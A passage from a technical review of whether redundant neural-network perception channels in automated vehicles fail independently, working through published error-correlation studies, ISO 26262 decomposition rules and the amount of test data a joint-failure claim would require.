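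Researchers could use existing ImageNet classifiers to test whether better vision networks share more errors than worse ones. They could sort the classifiers into groups of similar accuracy, as Goel and colleagues did with language models, and calculate κ within each group before and after correcting the labels. If κ rose with accuracy only before the correction, errors in the test labels would be the likely cause.

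## Tests on redundant perception

Most of the comparisons so far were made for purposes such as improving ensembles or finding out how closely networks resemble people. A smaller group of studies directly tests whether several networks can back each other up in a car's perception system. These studies mostly use small networks, and many of their test images are handwritten characters, but they report joint failure rates or enough data to calculate them.

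### Separate halves of the training data

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) investigated whether redundancy could reduce the very large amount of test data needed to show that an automated car is safer than a human driver. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on the 26 letters in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training data, the same architecture and the same initialiser (the rule for drawing the random starting weights), and repeated each of the eight combinations ten times.

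Only the training data noticeably affected the error correlation. The last column can be calculated from the two before it if both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

| Test images | Training data | ρ | Average accuracy | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters | Shared | 0.71 | 91.1% to 91.2% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST letters | Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 89.6% to 89.8% | 6.3% to 6.5% |
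| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.73 to 0.74 | 72.1% to 72.3% | 22% to 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.65 to 0.66 | 66.1% to 66.3% | 26% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered ρ but did not reduce joint failures. On the letters, two networks trained this way shared about 62% of their errors instead of 74%, but each made more errors, so they failed together about as often as two networks trained on the same data. On CIFAR-10, they failed together more often.

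The loss of accuracy with separate data is odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half of the training data to keep the comparison fair. Sharing the data should then not affect accuracy, but the gap is about 1.5 percentage points on the letters and 6 on CIFAR-10, far more than the variation between runs. One would expect such a gap if the networks with shared data had in fact learned from all of it. The table would then show that splitting a fixed dataset between two channels does not reduce joint failures. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, training on separate halves raised disagreement with almost no loss of accuracy, so separate data probably do make errors differ somewhat at equal accuracy.

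Splitting one dataset is also a mild change. If the full dataset contains hardly any wheelchair users, neither half will contain many. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, drawing a random half is one more random choice within the same development process, so two such networks can't on average do better than networks that fail independently. Separately collected data would change the process. The change of architecture was even milder, because the second design only added one convolutional layer to the first. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of larger changes of architecture.

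### Errors the networks are sure about

Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether failures become independent among images of similar difficulty. They used entropy as a stand-in for difficulty. Entropy is zero when a network gives all its probability to one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For each image, they added the two networks' entropies, then sorted the images by this sum into eight bands of equal size.

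The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. For pairs that shared data, architecture and initialiser, ρ was 1.0 in the four most confident bands of letters and 0.45 in the least confident. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 1.0 to 0.26. When pairs differed in all three, ρ in the least confident band dropped to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for CIFAR-10, but it stayed at or near 1.0 in the most confident bands. The hypothesis of independence failed in every band.

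A ρ of 1.0 means that whenever one network failed, the other did too. Errors are presumably rare on images that are easy for both networks, and some of those that occur may come from wrong labels or from letters that nobody could tell apart, such as a capital I and a small l. Others may be real mistakes that both networks make with full confidence. A car that relies on its channels when they are confident and agree would have no warning of these mistakes.

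Two separately trained runs fail independently on a fixed image by construction, so sorting images by a perfect measure of difficulty would bring ρ close to zero within each band. The remaining correlation shows that images with similar entropy still differ a good deal in how often networks fail on them. Multiplying failure rates is therefore unjustified even within an entropy band.

### A penalty for repeating a wrong answer

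To make the networks fail on different images, Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. Unlike the diversity terms that Abe and colleagues tested, this penalty applies only to images that at least one network gets wrong. If network A gives a wrong answer, the loss rises by

−λ ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability that network B gives to A's wrong answer. The same applies with the roles reversed. If A takes an "a" for an "o" and B gives "o" a probability of 0.9, the logarithmic part is 2.3. If B gives it 0.1, this part is only 0.11. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

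The penalty doesn't quite target joint failure. B can avoid it by answering "e", which is also wrong.

A moderate penalty helped on the letters. With λ at about 7.5, ρ fell to around 0.5 and joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. The paper defines joint accuracy in two ways, but the joint failure rate in its table is consistent with 93.5% being the share of images that at least one network gets right. If that is the definition used, joint failures fell from 6.5% to a little over 5.5%, while average accuracy fell slightly. Stronger penalties were harmful. At λ = 200, ρ was below 0.3, but average accuracy had dropped from over 91% to roughly 72%.

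The failures were not independent even in the least confident band, where the moderate penalty reduced ρ from 0.44 to 0.07 on the letters but only from 0.33 to 0.21 on CIFAR-10. Another loss, which penalised the correlation directly, made it negative but improved the performance of the set even less. This fits other attempts to train networks to make different errors, where lower correlation often came from extra errors.

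### Five views of one digit

To roughly imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, in which each handwritten digit is a cloud of points on a small three-dimensional grid. They rotated the digits by a different fixed angle for each of five networks and flattened the result into a picture, so each network received a view of the same digit from a different direction. The table compares these sets of five networks with sets of five that all received the same picture of a letter.

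| Five networks | Average ρ between pairs | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, one picture, trained separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Letters, one picture, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 85% to 91% | 97% | 90% |
| Letters, one picture, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 39% to 91% | 93% | 64% |
| Digits, five views, trained separately | 0.24 | 70% to 82% | 97% | 82% |
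| Digits, five views, λ = 100 | 0.15 | 17% to 75% | 88% | 22% |

Different views gave the lowest correlation of any set whose members still worked reasonably well. The individual networks in the fourth row made two to three times as many errors as those in the first, yet all five failed together on only 3% of the images, compared with 4% in the first row. A digit that is hard to read from one side may be easy to read from another, but when every network receives the same unreadable picture of a letter, none has a clearer view.

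Independent networks with the same accuracies would all be wrong together 0.09% of the time, so the 3% is still about thirty times that rate. For the letters, independent networks would all be wrong on about one image in 170,000, but the measured rate was one in 25.

It is unclear how much of the low correlation comes from the different views, because Gottschalk and colleagues give no results for five networks that all see the 3D digits from the same angle. The digits also had far fewer training examples than the letters (10,000 compared with 60,000), and unusual angles make them harder to recognise, so each network may have made many errors that the others did not. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and radar. They consider even these low correlations too high for the testing problem to be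 manageable.

### Other algorithms and altered pictures

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, compared more varied channels, including two that are not neural networks. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The other was a support vector machine, which separates classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin. The main network, a small convolutional one, misread 109 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Machida also ran it on shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the digits. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

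| Backup for the main network | Its own errors | Errors shared with the main network | Share of the main network's errors it gets right | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 33% | 0.40 |
| Fully connected network | 155 | 56 | 49% | 0.42 |
| Larger convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 58% | 0.46 |
| Same network, digit shifted | 393 | 70 | 36% | 0.33 |
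| Same network, digit rotated | 691 | 76 | 30% | 0.26 |
| Same network, noise added | 128 | 93 | 15% | 0.78 |

Choosing the backup with the lowest ρ would be a mistake here. The same network with rotated digits has the lowest ρ, but it corrects only about half as many errors as the larger convolutional network, which has one of the highest values. The random forest has almost the same ρ as the larger network, but the larger network corrects more than twice as many errors. The random forest works on very different principles, but it is too inaccurate to be a good backup.

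Each row comes from a single trained model, and Machida reports no result for a second run of the main network, so a new seed might have corrected nearly as many errors as the new architectures did. Some of the shared errors may also come from wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues counted at least 15 mislabeled images in the MNIST test set, and all three neural networks failed on only 29 images.

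The benefit was smaller on photographs of Belgian traffic signs. The fully connected network corrected 18% of the main network's 130 errors, and the larger convolutional network corrected 26%. Machida points out that the fully connected network recognised all 45 stop signs in the test, including the three that the main network missed, but three images are too few to show that it is better at recognising stop signs.

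A majority vote did not help on the digits. By Machida's calculation, a vote among the main network, the random forest and the support vector machine would have failed on 193 digits, compared with 109 for the main network alone and about 15 if their errors were independent. For the three neural networks, the published counts imply that a vote fails on about 90 digits, one more than the best network alone. All three networks failed on only 29 digits, but a majority vote also fails when only one network is right.

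In *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (Wen and Machida, 2023), the channels differed in both network and input. They used three architectures (LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50) and three versions of each picture: the original, one with added noise and one rotated by five degrees. Across five traffic-sign datasets, the most promising arrangement gave each network a different version of the picture.

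Wen and Machida also tried to predict the reliability of a three-way vote from measurements on pairs. Their basic formula assumes that on the inputs the least accurate network gets wrong, the other two fail independently. In Machida's digit experiment, this assumption would predict about 42 errors shared by the network, the random forest and the support vector machine, but there were 66. It would predict 17 for the three neural networks, but there were 29. With the pairwise overlaps fixed, underestimating how often all three are wrong overstates the failure rate of a vote and understates that of a system that needs only one correct channel.

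Wen and Machida report that the predictions were mostly within 0.017 of the observed reliability. For a system that is right 98% of the time, an error of 0.017 is almost as large as the failure rate of 0.02.

### Counting failures object by object

A classifier gives one answer per picture, so it is either right or wrong. A detector has to find every object in a picture, mark its position with a box and name it. It can miss a pedestrian or report one who is not there, and it may do both in the same picture while finding ten other objects correctly.

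Counting failures by picture can make redundant channels look much worse than they are. Suppose one detector misses the cyclist in a street scene and another misses the pedestrian. Both fail on the picture, but together they find everyone. Counting by picture also hides differences in severity, because two detectors that both miss a single parked car get the same score as two that both miss everything.

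Counting errors by object requires a rule for when a detection matches a real object. The usual rule requires the right label and enough overlap between the detected box and the correct one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detected box is the same size as the correct one but shifted sideways by a third of its width, the overlap is 0.5, a common threshold. A stricter threshold turns more detections into errors, and a real object whose detected box is too far off counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

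*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames, or misses one a mile away, and argues that only failures that affect safe driving should count. Two redundant channels may each briefly miss the same pedestrian without harm if they do so at different moments. A count of joint failures for a safety argument should probably include only relevant objects that both channels miss for long enough to affect the car's behaviour.

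### Coverage and certainty

Earlier studies defined measures only for classifiers. In *NV-DNN*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied N-version programming to neural networks and introduced a mutual error rate, which is the same as the all-wrong rate. Machida used coverage, the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty, the share that all models get right.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, adapt coverage and certainty to objects. For each picture, they collect everything that is really there and everything that any detector falsely reports. Call the number of these items N. Let B be the number of items that every detector gets wrong, and U the number that at least one gets wrong. A detector gets a real object wrong by missing it, and a false one by reporting it. Then

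coverage = 1 − average of B/N over all pictures

certainty = 1 − average of U/N over all pictures

In one example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. If results were counted by picture instead of by object, both measures would be zero because neither detector found everything.

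With two detectors, one minus coverage is a joint failure rate, counted per object, and coverage minus certainty is the error inconsistency. Nagao and Machida describe coverage as the best accuracy that any combination of the detectors could reach. This limit is generous, because a system could reach it only by keeping every object that only one detector correctly reports and rejecting every false alarm that only one detector raises, without knowing which is which.

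Coverage can also rise when a detector gets worse. Suppose a picture shows two pedestrians, and both detectors find the first and miss the second. Coverage is 1/2. If one detector now also reports two pedestrians who don't exist, N grows from 2 to 4 while B stays at 1, so coverage rises to 3/4 even though both detectors still miss the second pedestrian. A separate count of real objects that every detector misses would avoid this problem.

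### More detectors or more cameras

Nagao and Machida tested their measures in Carla, a driving simulator that supplies the correct bounding box for every object. They recorded 2,000 pictures with each of five cameras in one simulated town. In one series, they ran an increasing number of different detectors on the pictures from the centre camera. In the other, they ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on pictures from an increasing number of cameras, mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to either side of the centre.

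| Number of channels | Coverage, different detectors | Certainty, different detectors | Coverage, different cameras | Certainty, different cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.886 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

By these figures, a second detector halves the share of items that every channel gets wrong, from 19.4% to 9.6%, a reduction that takes five cameras to match.

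But this comparison is unfair, because Nagao and Machida scored the side cameras against the objects visible from the centre. A camera 30 centimetres to the side sees a pedestrian who is 60 centimetres wide shifted by half her width, at any distance. A perfect box around her would then overlap the correct box from the centre camera by only a third and count as an error. YOLOv8n's mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, was 0.52 with the centre camera, about 0.39 at 30 centimetres and between 0.21 and 0.24 at 60. Nagao and Machida attribute the side cameras' poor scores to displaced and hidden objects, but they don't describe a correction for the shift. Errors caused by the shift would lower certainty, and the extra false alarms could even raise coverage. The experiment therefore can't show whether it is better to add a second camera or a second detector.

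The comparison between detectors is more useful because they all processed the same picture. Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. The table shows five of them, and its last three columns are calculated from coverage and certainty.

| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Average share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 77% |
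| YOLOv8n and SSD | 0.847 | 0.725 | 15.3% | 12.2% | 72% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 9.6% | 17.9% | 52% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 0.922 | 0.729 | 7.8% | 19.3% | 45% |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 7.1% | 25.1% | 36% |

Two detectors from the YOLO family shared about three quarters of their errors. Adding a third YOLO detector helped little, as all three were still wrong together on 13.1% of the items. SSD, which has a different design, shared almost as many errors with YOLOv8n as YOLOv11n did, but the pairs with FCOS had much less overlap.

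These differences may be no larger than those between architectures on ImageNet, although they look larger. When only one detector reports an object that isn't there, that false alarm counts as an error the other doesn't share, so a detector that raises many false alarms will seem to fail independently. The published figures do not separate false alarms from misses. The detectors also come from different projects, so their training methods probably differ along with their architectures. Pictures from a single simulated drive are likely to show many of the same objects repeatedly, so 2,000 of them are less informative than 2,000 unrelated pictures would be.

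FCOS and SSD, the pair with the best coverage, also made a slightly worse combined detector than FCOS alone. Keeping every detection that either reported gave a mean average precision of 0.551, compared with 0.570 for FCOS. Keeping only the detections that both reported lowered the score to 0.445. In a car, the first rule would reduce missed pedestrians but cause more unnecessary braking, and the second would do the reverse.

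*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in the same simulator, in which the detectors' output controlled the car. The experiment combined three sizes of YOLOv5 by majority vote and damaged some of them by changing their weights at random. The car could tolerate one damaged network out of three. This is good evidence of protection against memory faults or tampering that affects one network. The experiment did not measure how often three undamaged networks miss the same pedestrian, and three sizes of one design may well share many errors.

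### Cameras, lidar and radar

Using different physical sensors should in principle make failures less correlated than anything tested so far. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works when it is too dark for a camera, and radar works in fog. The difficulty of an input then depends partly on the sensor, as it depended partly on the view with the 3D digits. But some causes of failure affect all the sensors, such as a van that completely hides a pedestrian.

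Very little public evidence shows how large this benefit is. A limited search found no joint failure rates for camera, lidar and radar detectors on real roads. Manufacturers may have measured these rates without publishing them.

The available studies cover related questions. The 2020 paper on sensors and safety models argues for two independent sensing systems, one of which might use only radar and lidar, because both would have to fail at the same moment. The argument assumes that the systems fail independently, but heavy rain or an oddly shaped vehicle might trouble both at once. The paper's own examples make the assumption appealing, because mud on a camera lens has nothing to do with metal plates that confuse radar.

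*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a simulated car with separate lidar, camera and radar detectors. A monitor compares their outputs in pairs to find objects that one of them missed, misplaced or misclassified. Such a monitor can catch errors that the detectors don't share, but if all three miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree and the monitor finds no error.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) tested a single-sensor detector, the lidar-based PointPillars, on 84 minutes of driving recorded in real traffic, taken from the Lyft dataset. The detector missed safety-relevant objects three times, for a total of 17 frames, or about 12 frames per hour, although the paper prints the rate as per second. PointPillars is an academic system that finds around 90% of objects. According to the paper, a real car with several cameras, lidars and radars should do much better. The improvement depends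 on how many of those 17 frames the other sensors would also have got wrong, which the paper does not report.

Researchers could begin to fill this gap with simultaneous camera and lidar recordings. They would run a separate detector on each sensor's data, match the detections by position in space rather than by image boxes, and count the labelled objects that both detectors miss. Given three misses in 84 minutes, they would probably need many hours of driving to find enough joint failures. The labels would also have to come from a source other than the two sensors being tested. People usually label such recordings by looking at the recorded data, so a pedestrian who appears in neither the camera image nor the lidar points would probably get no label, and the count would omit that joint failure.

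## What the measurements allow an independence claim to say

A manufacturer with two learned channels can use independence in a safety argument in two ways. It can multiply the channels' failure rates to get a joint failure rate, which requires full statistical independence. It can also split a strict safety requirement between the channels and develop each to a less strict one, which requires only that they be independent enough for the purpose.

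### What the standards say

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, is the main standard for electronic safety systems in cars. It grades requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. It allows a level D requirement to be split into two redundant level B requirements, which it calls ASIL decomposition. The components assigned these requirements must have "sufficient independence". If they don't, both requirements keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

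Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures. Semiconductor Engineering's glossary entry *ISO 26262* describes that analysis as a search for single events or causes that could defeat a required independence. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes the 2011 edition, which defines failures as dependent if their joint probability is not "the simple product of the unconditional probabilities of each of them". Components count as independent if no dependent failure between them can violate a safety goal. Taken literally, this means that two vision networks with a positive ρ are not independent unless the failures they share cannot violate a safety goal.

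Engineers analysing dependent failures could easily rule out a shared power supply and a shared chip, and declare two networks independent even though both learned from the same photographs. ISO excludes the nominal performance of systems from Part 9, and a network that misses a pedestrian while working exactly as trained has no broken part. Engineers usually treat such a miss as a performance limit, which belongs to a separate field, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). BSI, the British standards body, makes this separation in its worked example of a traffic-sign detector, which leaves hardware and platform faults to be handled elsewhere. The paper that the engineering society SAE announced as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to performance limits.

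An accepted decomposition also doesn't justify multiplying the channels' failure rates to get a joint rate. Decomposition determines how strictly a manufacturer has to develop each channel. ISO notes that it does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures. Systematic failures come from the design and are the closer match to a network's learned mistakes, but Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* points out that the analysis required for them doesn't deal with probabilities.

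The standard acknowledges that comparing two channels can fail to expose a shared error. In one of its examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by similar amounts, the system reports no fault, and the standard calls this a common mode failure. Comparing two detectors likewise reveals no fault when both miss the same pedestrian.

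Newer documents deal with AI directly. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers inadequate outputs of AI components as well as faults in them. The August 2024 draft puts architectural redundancy in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its measures for reducing risk, but as a technical report it sets no requirements either. The technical specification that will follow it is meant to include requirements. The specification's third part, on examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Part 9 of ISO 26262 is also under revision. A limited search found no published limit, in these documents or elsewhere, on the error correlation allowed between two learned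 channels.

### From error correlation to joint failures

The definition of ρ is enough to work out what a given correlation does to a pair of channels. If both have failure rate p, solving it for the joint failure rate gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the independent rate, and the second is the excess due to correlation. The middle column of the table uses p = 0.0001. The last column shows the highest failure rate each channel can have if the pair is to fail together on at most one input in 100 million.

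| ρ | Both fail, if each fails on 1 in 10,000 | Failure rate allowed for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.6 | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most fields would treat as zero, makes joint failures here about a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts. Dividing the formula by p shows why. When the main channel fails, the backup also fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ if failures are rare. Adding an equally good backup can therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of at most about 1/ρ, however good both channels are.

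Most published error correlations between vision networks are between about 0.3 and 0.8, which would limit the improvement to a factor of 1.3 to 3. At ρ = 0.6, splitting a requirement of one failure in 100 million inputs between channels hardly relaxes it, because each channel may still fail on only one input in 60 million.

### The data needed to show a low correlation

For the joint failure rate to come near the product, ρ has to be about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much data it would take to show this. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N inputs has a standard error of about 1/√N. To rule out a correlation above p with 95% confidence, 1.645/√N must be no larger than p, so

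N ≥ 2.7 / p²

For p = 0.0001, this is about 270 million labelled inputs. Showing directly that the pair fails together on fewer than one in 100 million inputs would take about 3/p², or 300 million, inputs without a joint failure. Proving independence first and then multiplying the failure rates therefore takes almost as many inputs as testing the pair directly.

So many inputs are needed because only joint failures can distinguish a ρ of zero from one of 0.0001, and two independent channels would fail together only about three times in 270 million inputs. A direct test has the same limit because it counts the same events. Three events are also too few for the approximation behind the formula, and an exact calculation suggests that about 500 million inputs would be needed for an even chance of success.

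Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the test data needed for a car that is safer than a human driver. They started from Germany's 2019 rate of roughly one traffic death per 250 million kilometres. On their most favourable assumptions, the car has to be ten times safer than that, perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, and one labelled frame is enough for every ten metres driven. The last two costs in the table use their lowest price per frame, about 78 cents.

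| What is tested | Labelled frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two channels, if independent | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels, if ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

Independence would reduce the cost from about a third of Germany's annual economic output to a sum that a carmaker could easily pay. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies that sum by about 700. Even the figure in the last row holds only if ρ is already known to be 0.01, and Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations this low are rare in nature.

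Less ambitious claims need much less data. If the pair gets through N inputs without a joint failure, the joint failure rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence, and ρ is below about 3/(Np). With p = 0.0001, 300,000 inputs would be enough to show that ρ is below 0.1, and 3 million that it is below 0.01. But a pair with a ρ of 0.4 would fail together about 12 times in 300,000 inputs, so most pairs would probably not pass even the easier test. (The formula with 2.7 doesn't work for these targets. For ρ below 0.1 it would ask for only 270 inputs, on which the main channel would probably not fail once.)

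### From benchmarks to the road

The published correlations come from benchmarks, and applying them to a car requires several more assumptions. The most important is about how error correlation changes as failures become rarer. Benchmark networks typically fail on 5% to 30% of images. Two networks that each fail on 10% with a ρ of 0.6 fail together 6.4 times as often as independent ones would. If ρ stays at 0.6 as each network's failure rate falls to 0.0001, they fail together on about 6 inputs in 100,000. If the factor of 6.4 stays constant instead, they fail together on about 6 in 100 million, nearly a thousand times less often.

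Two channels that each fail on one input in 10,000 can have a high or low error correlation ρ. Suppose that one input in 10,000 shows a completely hidden pedestrian, and that both channels fail on all of these inputs and no others. Then ρ is 1. Now suppose instead that one input in 100 is slightly difficult, and that each channel independently fails on 1% of those. Each channel's failure rate is the same, but ρ is only about 0.01. Benchmarks don't show which case a good perception system resembles, so a correlation measured on them could be too high or too low for that system.

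A car's camera also records each pedestrian in many successive frames, while a benchmark consists of separate photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken within a metre of each other are highly correlated, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 25 frames a second records 18 frames in ten metres. A million frames may therefore contain only about 56,000 separate observations, and an analysis that treats every frame as a new trial will overstate its precision.

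The correlation also changes when misses are counted per encounter instead of per frame. Suppose each channel misses pedestrians in 2% of frames. Half of these misses are momentary and random. The other half are of an unusual 1% of pedestrians, whom both channels miss for the whole encounter. Frame by frame, ρ is about 0.5. If only a miss that lasts the whole encounter is dangerous, each channel fails on the same 1% of pedestrians, so ρ is 1 and the backup is useless. In this case the frame-by-frame correlation makes the backup look more useful than it is, even though the frame-by-frame miss rate overstates how often each channel fails dangerously.

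Anyone claiming independence also has to state what counts as one trial. If each channel fails on one isolated frame in a million and the car processes 100 frames per kilometre, multiplying the per-frame rates gives one expected joint failure in 10 billion kilometres. Multiplying the per-kilometre rates gives one in 100 million kilometres, because it also counts cases where the two channels fail at different moments in the same kilometre.

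Averages over a test set can hide the conditions that matter most. Suppose each channel fails on one input in 100,000 in ordinary conditions and on one in 100 in heavy rain at night, which makes up 1% of driving. Even if the failures are independent within each condition, both channels fail together on one input in a million, which is 83 times the product of their average failure rates. Almost all of these joint failures occur in the rain. A test set in which only one input in a thousand shows such rain would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of ten. The correlation within a hazardous condition can also be higher or lower than the average. Fog, for example, may cause both channels to fail, or it may mostly affect one design.

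The switch from classification to detection also introduces errors whose overall direction is unknown. ImageNet's ambiguous labels inflate its correlations, so these may overstate how often two detectors fail together. But two detectors that miss the same pedestrian give the same wrong answer, so comparing outputs catches fewer shared failures than it does on ImageNet. Engineers can also set a detector to report lower-confidence detections, which reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms. A joint failure rate therefore applies only to a particular pair of detectors at particular settings.

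Simulated driving closes some of these gaps but introduces another, because a simulator can miss failures that appear in physical tests. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe tests on a self-driving golf cart whose lidar was meant to back up the camera by detecting obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, they found a case where the lidar either failed to detect such an obstacle or measured its distance badly. The problem had not shown up in simulation, which therefore made the backup look safer than it was, though this is evidence from a single prototype.

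### Useful without being independent

Supporters of redundancy can argue for it without claiming independence. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues call diversity a sound principle and recommend it especially for safety mechanisms. They conclude from the 1986 missile programs and a large programming competition that diverse systems fail 10 to 100 times less often on average.

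That estimate is too optimistic for neural networks on present evidence. By the formula above, an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude needs a ρ between 0.1 and 0.01, and hardly any published pair of vision networks comes close. A factor of two or three is more realistic, and would still be a considerable gain for a car, which would miss at most half as many pedestrians.

The opposing position is that a difference in design is no evidence of independence. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, a slightly different architecture had no visible effect on ρ. Other industries have the same reservation about multiplying failure probabilities. Iddir (2015) notes in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* that the reliability standard ISO 12489 adds a qualification about common causes to the calculation that gives N identical devices a joint failure probability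 of p to the power N.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diverse channels but warn that "Independence of failures should not be assumed", and they advise engineers to base the correlation on experimental data where possible. A manufacturer can accept that a second channel is worth adding without accepting any particular number for the pair.

A second channel can make a system less safe if it is used to justify a worse first channel. Suppose a system brakes if either channel sees a pedestrian. Adding a backup to an unchanged main channel can't increase the number of missed pedestrians, although it may cause more false alarms. But suppose the manufacturer replaces a channel that fails on one input in 100 million with two that each fail on one in 10,000, expecting the pair to match the original because their failures are independent. If the correlation between their failures, ρ, is actually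 0.4, the pair fails 4,000 times as often as the channel it replaced. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore much more dangerous when it is used to justify decomposition than when it is used to justify an additional safeguard.

### How long a measurement lasts

Even a good measurement of joint failures applies only to the versions measured. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to distinguish ordinary network traffic from attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. Accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network was wrong on 784 sessions that the original had classified correctly. Those sessions were less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of the retrained network's errors.

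They call these new errors regression faults. Retraining a camera network could make it miss a type of obstacle that it previously recognised and the lidar already misses, even if its average accuracy improves. They didn't observe this in a pair of perception channels, but their results give no reason to rule it out. The old joint failure rate is therefore unreliable after an update to either network, and could be too high or too low.

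### Evidence from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the kinds of evidence that a manufacturer could offer, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A list of design differences | An expectation that some mistakes will differ |
| A check for shared data, pretrained networks and hardware | The absence of particular common causes |
| Published correlations for similar networks | A rough guess at ρ |
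| Joint failures of the actual pair on a benchmark or in simulation | A choice between candidate backups, and a list of shared weaknesses |
| Joint failures of the actual pair in recordings from the intended operating conditions | An upper limit on the joint failure rate in those conditions |
| The same count, continued in use and repeated after every update | An upper limit that applies to the current versions |

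Only the last two kinds of evidence support a number in a safety argument. The check for shared origins is still worth doing early, because it can expose a bad pair of networks before anyone pays for road data. The order of the second and third rows is debatable, because a published correlation at least measures shared errors, though in other networks.

In the last two rows, the limit comes from counting joint failures, which doesn't require assuming independence or multiplying the channels' miss rates. Suppose a manufacturer records two million separate encounters with pedestrians, labeled independently of both channels. Each channel misses 200 pedestrians, including 80 that both miss. Independence would predict 0.02 shared misses. The measured joint failure rate is 4 in 100,000, and its 95% upper limit is just under 5 in 100,000. The manufacturer can then claim that, on this mix of encounters,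 these two versions miss the same pedestrian fewer than 5 times in 100,000, and that the backup catches roughly 60% of the main channel's misses.

A claim about heavy rain would need a separate count. If 20,000 of the encounters took place in heavy rain and none produced a joint miss, the upper limit for those conditions would be 15 in 100,000. That is three times the limit for all encounters together, because the sample is much smaller.
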